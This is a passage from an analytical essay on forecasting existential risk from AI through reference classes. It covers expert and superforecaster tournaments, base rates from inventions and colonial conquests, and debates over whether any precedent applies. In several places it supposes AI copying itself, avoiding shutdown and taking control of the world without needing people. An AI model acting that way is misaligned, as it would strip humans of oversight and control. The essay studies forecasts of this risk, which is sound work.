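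The study has other weaknesses. The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, and the researchers didn't assign experts to methods at random. Experts who could recall several similar conflicts may also have understood the new one better, in which case their knowledge would explain part of the result.

Analogies that experts or people close to them had lived through gave the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 37% for analogies they knew only from other people's accounts. AI forecasters lack the advantage of direct experience when they use historical analogies such as Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which they know only from such accounts.

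Green and Armstrong suspect that people without a procedure stop looking once they find an analogy that supports what they already expect. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

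### Investments and films

Using more cases does seem to help when many good ones are available. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class worked better for private-equity decisions than a few analogies the investor already knew. Their method for predicting film revenues, which combines reference classes with reasoning from similar cases, did better than regression models. Studios have released thousands of films and recorded much the same facts about each. Past takeovers are more like the conflicts Green and Armstrong studied, which are few and hard to compare.

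McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* gives figures for what seems to be the same private-equity test. The investors first expected a median return of about 50% on an investment they were already making. They then compared it with similar investments and found their estimate was more than double the return on the closest ones. The magazine presents the second view as more accurate but doesn't report what the investment eventually earned. The test therefore shows that a reference class can expose optimism, but not that it predicts well.

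The method does not always improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong cite an earlier study in which a procedure based on similar cases predicted sales from shop promotions no better than an experienced buyer did.

### The 2022 tournament

The most ambitious attempt to forecast AI's threat to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts on various threats and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They explained their forecasts in writing, argued in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

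The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. A catastrophe here means at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. The last row covers AI alone, and its experts are AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
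| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The tournament asked about two of the four outcomes on the scale, extinction and mass death. It did not ask about loss of rule or loss of property, which is how many of the historical cases ended. A superforecaster who thought AI would probably take control of the world but leave people alive could still have answered 0.38% to the extinction question.

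Participants had few real base rates for AI. Many superforecasters expected the current excitement about AI to end in disappointment because every earlier wave had. Others argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. These were opinions rather than records of past events, and they may have influenced participants to give similar estimates.

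Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence carefully, but less so if participants were looking for support for their existing beliefs and faced no prospect of an embarrassing result in their lifetimes. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

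A more charitable explanation is that two people who start from different reference classes can both weigh the evidence fairly and still be far apart after four months of argument. They have no outcomes to correct them, and argument can't take the place of outcomes. Roth and Tolbert's hospital models come to agree only because their predictions can be checked against whether patients return.

There are other reasons to doubt the medians. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some of the discussion was poor. One participant recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would be born in the future.

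The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events. Experts and superforecasters are presumably less affected by wording, but nobody has shown by how much. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Some critics conclude that such forecasts shouldn't guide policy.

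### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, and a version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The organisers recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about one. They found the worried experts through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The organisers chose people who disagreed because they wanted to find out why, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't measure opinion in general.

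The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. The institute tested four explanations for the gap:

1. **Poor engagement.** The evidence was moderately against this, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.
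2. **Different expectations for the next few years.** These explained little. The groups looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring them closer, and one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average.
3. **Different expectations for the long run.** These mattered a lot.
4. **Different views of how the world works in general.** These seemed to matter too.

One of the best short-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected the answer to raise their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. People who are confident that a warning sign won't appear can't expect to learn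 much from watching for it, even if seeing it would alarm them.

The groups agreed about more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, a collapse in population and very low well-being. They disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

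The fourth explanation reflects a disagreement over reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of reference class could explain the gap between forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. Suppose someone divides their belief between two classes: the arrival of a far more capable species, with Freitas-Groff's 50% loss of megafauna as its rate, and an ordinary century, with a rate of about zero. They would reach 20% by giving the first class a weight of 40%, and 0.12% by giving it a weight of 0.24%. The participants didn't calculate their forecasts this way, but two people could agree on every fact about the megafauna and still produce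 forecasts this different.

The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the study suggested that this had more to do with the burden of proof than with temperament. Nothing like advanced AI has existed before and no technology has wiped out humanity, so a sceptic can point to the record, while a worrier has to explain why the future will be different. Another reader replied that this doesn't help the worriers, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. Both readers assume that the relevant record is the record of technology, but the worried group also had a record to point to, and it was grim.

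### AI as one more invention

Counting inventions is the most natural way to put the sceptics' record into numbers. Since no invention has caused human extinction, the answer depends on how a forecaster treats an event that has never happened. The usual tool is a Beta prior, which works like a set of imaginary past cases. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior adds *a* imaginary extinctions and *b* imaginary survivals to the real record. After *n* real inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

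*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, this becomes the familiar 0.5/(*n* + 1). Freitas-Groff counts threatening inventions in three ways. The counts below are the ones implied by the fifty-year estimates:

| What counts as one invention | Implied *n* | Estimated chance of extinction | Rate at which *n* survivals would have a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention that might have seemed able to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
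| Each distinct category of such inventions | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| A number inferred from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening | 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The last column comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01 for *p*. With nine categories, even a 40% risk from each would leave a 1% chance that humanity survived all of them, so a record this short can't rule out much.

AI makes the counting harder. If every AI model is a separate invention, 500 harmless models bring the estimate down to 0.1%. If AI is a single unfinished invention, those models are no evidence of how it will turn out. Someone who fears only models more capable than any so far would treat AI as a single invention, while someone who sees steady progress would count each model separately.

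The prior matters as much as the count. When *n* is zero, Freitas-Groff's formula gives 50%, which implies that the first dangerous invention in history had an even chance of killing everybody. A forecaster who started at 1% and gave that prior the same weight would use Beta(0.01, 0.99) and get an answer fifty times lower for every *n*. Freitas-Groff accepts that the estimates are probably too high for this reason and treats them as something like an upper limit.

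A list of past inventions can also understate the risk of extinction. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to make the list, so any list will show no extinctions, whether past risks were tiny or large. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. Near misses and smaller disasters would be better evidence, because people survive to count them.

Freitas-Groff uses the same method to estimate how often an important invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. There are some real cases here, so the prior matters less, but the definition still matters a great deal. The fifty-year estimate is 1.3% for any historic invention and 17.8% for inventions that might have seemed likely to transform the world. Neither figure shows who gained and who lost from a transformation, such as the one farm tractors brought to both horses and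 farmers.

### AI as an alarm or an organisation

A second way to avoid treating AI as a newcomer is to compare it with other things that people have said could end humanity. Freitas-Groff gives two reasons to do this. One is that the case for extinction by AI is, for now, mostly an argument, so it is relevant how similar arguments have turned out. The other is that killing every human is hard by any means, so the risk from each proposed cause should be of roughly the same order of magnitude.

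The extinction probabilities in this class come from models and are not base rates in the usual sense, because none of the threats has ever caused human extinction. The highest, for bioterrorism, is about 1 in 89,000 a year, and it depends on extrapolating from the death tolls of much smaller attacks to eight billion deaths. The figure for an asteroid more than ten kilometres wide is 1 in 1.5 million for an average year, but 1 in 150 million for a year in this century, now that astronomers track the large ones. Nobody has anything like an asteroid survey for AI, so 1 in 1.5 million is the fairer comparison.

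Expert judgement can also change these numbers a lot. One of Freitas-Groff's sources puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ends civilisation or kills everyone at 1 in 2 million a year, or about 0.004% by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, who thought the AI experts were too pessimistic, gave a median of 0.074% for extinction alone, nearly twenty times as high.

Freitas-Groff expects this class to give too low an estimate for AI, because an asteroid isn't trying to kill anyone. A system pursuing a goal could look for survivors and adapt when people resisted. That seems right, so the class is useful mainly to someone who doubts that AI will have goals of its own.

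States and companies pursue goals, and as groups they can outthink any individual. Freitas-Groff estimates that they eventually control about 40% of the resources that individuals might otherwise have had. Most people who live under them would be classed as coexistence or loss of rule on the outcome scale, and none of these organisations has wiped out humanity.

Freitas-Groff considered two other measures of what people lost to organisations. Linguists have predicted that 90% of minority languages will disappear, and the self-employed share of workers in the United States has fallen from nearly all before the Industrial Revolution to about 10%. Freitas-Groff left both out of the estimates because they reflect absorption more than extinction. That is reasonable when forecasting extinction, but they may be the most informative numbers in the reference class for forecasting how people will live.

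Organisations are a flawed comparison for AI because they are made of people. A government that killed all its citizens would have no soldiers or tax collectors left, and a company without staff or customers would close. An AI that could run its own power stations would not depend on people in this way.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

None of the forecasts of extinction can be scored yet, but many forecasts of AI's abilities can. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

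| Result that AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The four AI results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. Both groups overestimated progress in clean technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about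 equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules are crude outside views. They did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so their success is weak evidence that they would work when the world might change abruptly.

Some shorter-term forecasts of AI have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI describes the forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as fairly close, but a later correction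 raised the result to 72.6%, nearly 13 points above the forecast.

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. One who reviewed their own predictions for 2025 found that they had somewhat overestimated progress on AI benchmarks and greatly underestimated AI revenue.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular survey, described in *Introducing LEAP*, of a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast. The institute revised its report after readers found a mistake in the framing of one question. The fifth round, published on 23 February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects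 to the institute's description of their answers as "bullish". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. Predicting when AI will win a forecasting contest is little help in predicting what happens to people afterwards.

### Whether being wrong about speed matters

The tournament gave no evidence that the people who were right about AI's progress were also right about its dangers. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

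The superforecasters' mistakes about speed explain part of their low estimates. In a follow-up question, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, but at 1% if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. Someone who now thinks this nearly certain should therefore raise a superforecaster's estimate roughly four times, which still leaves it at a third of the AI experts' 3%. The remaining difference has to come from what the two groups expect AI to do once it exists.

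Colonial history shows that a forecaster can predict who will gain power without being able to predict how they will treat the people already there. Someone in 1750 who foresaw steamships, railways and machine guns might have predicted that Europe would soon rule most of the world, but not that the people of India and Tasmania would fare so differently under the British.

Speed could still affect how AI treats people, because fast progress leaves less time to find out what a system values before it becomes powerful. The sceptics' mistake may also extend beyond mathematics tests. They thought extinction unlikely largely because the world usually changes slowly, and superforecasters who expected AI to change slowly were wrong. If both forecasts came from the same reference class, its failure on AI progress is a reason to give it less weight on extinction. That doesn't justify using the mammoths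 as the reference class instead, because a fast newcomer may still need the incumbents, or they may be able to control it.

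## Arguments that no reference class applies

The sceptics and the worried experts in the 2023 study started from different historical records. Other people would use neither record. Some say AI is so unlike past cases that forecasters have to reason from causes instead. Others say "outside view" now covers so many methods that the label gives a forecast no authority. A third group says any probability of an AI catastrophe is too unreliable to guide policy.

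The lack of a suitable reference class doesn't by itself favour either restricting AI development or leaving it unrestricted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for over twenty years that AI could kill everyone, thinks that no past case is a good guide to it. So do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. But Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting its development.

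### Where the outside view works

In Yudkowsky's invented dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a character called Plato argues that waking comes from sleep, so life must come from death, and souls must therefore exist in Hades. His opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different. Plato answers that managers of late software projects always say their project is different too.

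Phaecrinon replies that the outside view works for textbooks and Christmas shopping because similar things delay them each time. He says that death is a different process from sleep, and that he could just as easily compare life to a candle that burns out. Two people who choose different comparisons can't show each other to be wrong, but if they argue about what happens inside the process, they may at least find something to test.

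Phaecrinon accepts that this kind of reasoning is far less certain than a forecast of Christmas shopping, and that neither view may work for some problems. He would draw even a tentative conclusion only when the arguments were very lopsided. Yudkowsky has since become much less tentative, co-writing a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

Yudkowsky later proposed that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. The megafauna fail this test as a class for humanity, since mammoths and giant sloths were far more like each other than like us. But a class can also pass because its members have little in common. Rats, Normans and sheep farmers in Tasmania differ so much that AI hardly stands out among them, and in its ability to talk and plan it is closer to the Normans than the rats are.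 The test is a good way to catch false precision, but passing it doesn't make a class informative.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for disputes like one he had about whether AI would rapidly improve itself. One opponent classed the idea with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry, and inferred that the economy might start doubling every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of design by humans, after which nothing went on as before.

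He pointed out that one of these classes would look right in hindsight whatever happened. If a single AI raced ahead of everyone, people would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare it to farming, and if nothing happened, to a failed prophecy. These comparisons would not help anyone choose a class beforehand. He also objected to people using a class to end the discussion by treating any further argument about details as a sign of bias.

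A reader replied that Yudkowsky was also choosing a reference class, because insisting on details put AI among the things that people understand best by ignoring how similar things turned out. Yudkowsky answered that this was like calling atheism a religion or bald a hair colour. He is right that reasoning from causes is different from choosing a class. But anyone who trusts that reasoning needs evidence that it works on questions like this one, and that evidence would have to come from earlier attempts.

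People have argued since at least 2005 about how to collect evidence on predictions of supposedly unprecedented events. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an exchange on a mailing list, one person suggested counting how many past predictions of this kind came true. Another replied that if the class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. Someone in the same exchange asked why the class shouldn't be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. The objection is fair when someone chooses a class with an answer in mind. It applies less to a count whose rules both sides accept before they see the results, but nobody seems to have done such a count.

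### Causal claims also need history

You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it, or because you know how one of its chemicals disrupts the link between nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) to explain why he prefers to predict from causes rather than resemblances. Hanson replied that his categories came from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, summarizes Hanson's general advice to avoid ideas that apply only to the distant future and to check the ones you use on nearby cases.

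Yudkowsky asked how anybody could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that an imaginary observer might not have had enough evidence to forecast it well. This is a large concession because the arrival of humans is the precedent that worries people most. But it also weakens Yudkowsky's position, since an observer reasoning from causes would have had no tested theory of intelligence either.

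Causal arguments can also be tested against past cases. The claim that the more intelligent party ends up in control implies that chimpanzees should control mice, and they don't. The claim that newcomers treat incumbents worse when they have no use for them fits Tasmania and India, but fits Mexico badly because of disease. Past arrivals can therefore be evidence for or against a theory of what AI will do, even if they can't provide a base rate. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* argued that things that look alike often have similar causes, so resemblance is some evidence unless there is a reason to think the causes differ.

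Yudkowsky's side can answer that a superintelligence would be outside the range in which anyone has tested these theories. *Don't Worry*, an essay about nuclear chain reactions, gives an example in which evidence of safety under known conditions was little use once people could change those conditions. A chain reaction in natural uranium normally dies out, but engineers then slowed the neutrons with moderators and made plutonium.

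A forecaster can give an imaginary superintelligence whatever ability would defeat a particular objection. If someone says that AI will need people to run power stations, the forecaster can reply that a clever enough system will build robots. That may be true, but the argument then needs evidence about robots. Without such evidence, no observation could count against the argument.

### A label for too many methods

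Kokotajlo, who used Cortés as a precedent for takeover, proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view". Someone had told him that nobody had seen an AGI takeoff, so any attempt to understand one had to use the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

He listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. One model of when AI would arrive appeared on both his outside-view and inside-view lists.

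Kokotajlo's main worry was that people were claiming the outside view's authority for other methods. The studies that made the outside view respectable tested forecasts from similar cases, and they don't show that a feeling of weirdness is reliable. Kokotajlo still likes reference classes, trends and analogies. He only wants people to name the method they are using, so that others can ask which class they chose and why.

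Yudkowsky predicted that people who followed this advice would just start calling everything "reference class forecasting". Another reader thought "outside view" was still a useful term for statistical reasoning that doesn't depend on a causal model, and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". His example was an argument that human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power, because AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect when computers reached an insect's computing power. But Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached roughly insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had said around 1990 that it had just done so. Clever people had been forming this impression for decades, which was a good reason to distrust it.

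It was a weaker reason to expect slow progress. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so people who rejected the insect argument could still have been wrong about its conclusion. An outside view of how often a kind of argument fails doesn't show what will happen instead.

Giving the methods separate names would make the dispute about AI clearer. The sceptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly is closer to a trend than to a reference class, and using the median of a survey means deferring to other people. Both methods may be sensible, but a study of textbook projects isn't evidence for either of them.

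### When an explanation replaces the class

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, sees the outside view as ordinary learning from data. In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), he compares it to a regression that predicts how long a project will take from its budget, staff and similar features. If the project manager's estimate differs from the regression's, either the manager's model is missing something or the manager is biased.

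Armstrong thinks people stop arguing over which reference class applies once they have a good explanation. One of his examples is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A minister who rewards schools for better test scores may get better scores without better education. People who know only the slogan might argue about whether a new target belongs in the class of failures, but knowing that schools can manipulate their own scores also lets them predict the exceptions. A central bank can target national income fairly safely, because no shoe factory gains by falsifying its sales to try to change interest rates.

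When no explanation is known, he asks whether one is likely to exist. Decades of steady improvement in computer chips probably have some common cause. He doubts that one cause links the evolution of brains, the start of farming and the industrial revolution, because each has its own local explanation and there are only a few data points. One reader disagreed, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread might link several of them.

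We can apply the same test to newcomers by asking whether a discovery about one class would change anyone's mind about another. If archaeologists proved that the climate killed the mammoths, historians of British India would have nothing to revise, which suggests that the classes don't share one underlying rate. But if historians found that the British had spared Indians for some reason unrelated to taxes or soldiers, forecasters should be a little less confident in every class that usefulness protects people.

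Armstrong makes an exception for evidence of human bias, which he thinks can apply across subjects. Doctors with authority and education were useless or harmful for most of history, so authority and education alone are poor reasons to trust a forecast of AI, whether reassuring or alarming.

### Whether the probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that people may forecast whatever they like. They object to governments acting on the results. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

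1. **From past cases.** They think extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
2. **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
3. **From judgement.** In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it was indistinguishable from zero on a graph.

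Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't show whose judgement to trust. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell from their Brier scores which forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

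This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that the scores mix rare events with common ones. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were the right probability for each, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred forecasts of rare events could therefore reveal the habit. But a forecaster who passed this test on floods and coups might be bad at forecasting AI, so their doubt about whether skill carries over is the better argument.

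Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" are vaguer than numbers. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand. The second, who had given the attack an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

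The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times their stated figure. This supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman also describes a Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some newspapers were still saying that no invasion would come. The invasion began on 24 February. Forecasters had satellite pictures of troops and many earlier invasions to learn from. This one success shows that a changing probability can be useful before a crisis, but it doesn't show that a probability of human extinction would be useful.

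### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable, and Hickman asked how much the risk would increase. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a cruder version of the mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a criticism of the economist Tyler Cowen. People say that nobody has any idea what will happen, and conclude that "it’ll be fine". In a discussion of *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, another writer read Cowen as making a claim about how to act: our civilisation depends on treating Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that nobody can reasonably put a number on) optimistically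 and letting people try things.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to that reading than to the fallacy. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people, so they discuss why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but not why forecasters might understate it. Placing the burden there is reasonable when a society can correct its mistakes, but harder to defend when the risk is extinction or a loss of control as lasting as Mexico's in Texas.

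Another of their readers raised a difficulty for both sides. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk if nobody does anything, then ask how much a defence would reduce it. There is no equivalent baseline for AI, because AI exists only through human activity and companies work on controlling it simply to make a good product. A minister needs to know how the risk would differ between two policies, and a single probability of doom can't be used to work that out.

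Narayanan and Kapoor have since compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they reject treating it like a separate species. They do not mean that its effects will be small, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. But electricity and the internet are a reference class, even if nobody calculates a base rate from them. That class is easier to defend for forecasting how fast businesses will adopt AI, which has many precedents, than for forecasting whether AI will stay under control.

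Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct unless a future break occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a new organisation that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and institutions will adapt more slowly, and they want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore narrower than it looks. Both sides accept that the record of past technology could stop being a guide, but they disagree about how likely that is and whether to act before it happens.

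### Ranges and robust decisions

A forecaster who rejects a single probability can use imprecise probability, which means keeping every probability the evidence allows and working out what each one implies. Kyburg's range from 0.6% to 50% is an example. If the same action is best under every probability in the set, the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

Often they don't agree. Take the three invented extinction rates from before, 0.1%, 5% and 50%, and suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A cheap measure costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk, while a drastic one costs 100 and removes four-fifths. These are the expected total costs:

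| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 5% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 50 | 500 |
| Cheap measure | 1.8 | 41 | 401 |
| Drastic measure | 100.2 | 110 | 200 |

Each rate supports a different policy. Averaging the rates doesn't settle which policy to choose, because the arithmetic mean (18.4%) supports the drastic measure and the geometric mean of odds (3.6%) supports the cheap one.

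A cautious minister could choose the policy with the best worst case, which is the drastic measure. Another common rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy's cost and the lowest cost available at that rate. This also leads to the drastic measure, whose largest regret is about 99, compared with 201 for the cheap measure and 300 for doing nothing. But if the minister removes the 50% class, both rules lead to the cheap measure. Whoever sets the top of the range largely decides the policy, so the dispute over which classes to include continues.

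Ranges can also be slow to narrow. Ten-to-one evidence of danger turns a range of 0.1% to 50% into one of about 1% to 91%. Ranges can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on the same event. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $5. Someone who puts the event's probability anywhere between 10% and 80% could refuse each bet in turn, because each looks bad at one end of the range.

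Giving a range also requires a list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with drug safety, where regulators already know to look for liver damage and estimate how likely it is at a given dose. Some harms from AI may have no precedent, and perhaps nobody has thought of them yet. The four-outcome scale, for example, has no obvious place for a future in which people merge with AI systems.

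Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies avoid much of this, because they help even if the risk is negligible. Faster repair of insecure software would protect people from human criminals even if no AI ever became hostile. But even the cheap measure in the table fails this standard unless it has some other benefit, since it costs more than it saves when the risk is 0.1%. A government that adopts only policies that meet the standard comes close to assuming that the risk is low, and it will have done far too little if the risk is really 50%.

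### Using base rates to find what is new

Jacob Steinhardt, who studies AI, agrees that the present is very unlike the past but thinks base rates can show which differences matter. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about a 2% chance of one each year. Events that kill 10% are about a tenth as common, which gives roughly a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

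All 11 catastrophes were wars, famines or epidemics. People have invented a great many things, and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so new technology alone is a poor reason to expect one. Steinhardt instead looks for what the causes of human catastrophes and animal extinctions had in common. Some were natural events that were huge from the start. Others were self-replicating organisms whose victims had no defences, or groups of people who coordinated to take land or power.

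AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, and companies might train it to coordinate in far larger groups than people can. Steinhardt therefore expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5%. The 10 points are his own judgement and don't come from the count.

He also asks why most predators don't wipe out their prey. When prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. Humans escaped this limit because they could eat something else while they hunted the last mammoths. A disease is also more likely to wipe out a species if the disease can survive in another one. A newcomer is most dangerous when it doesn't depend on its victims, as the human cases also suggested about rulers and their subjects.

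This approach also selects on the outcome. Steinhardt found the shared features by looking at disasters, but many harmless things have them too. Garden plants copy themselves, and churches and football leagues coordinate large numbers of people. Few introduced species are known to have driven others extinct. To learn how much a feature raises the risk, a forecaster would also have to count the cases that had it and did no harm.

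Steinhardt's count is rough because he took it from Wikipedia's lists, which probably miss many older disasters. He also isn't sure that years are the right unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before, so a constant rate per doubling would imply far more catastrophes per decade now, which he doesn't see in the data. He found no study of whether more intelligent species are more likely to drive others extinct, though he did find one claiming that more intelligent mammals were more likely to survive the spread of humans.
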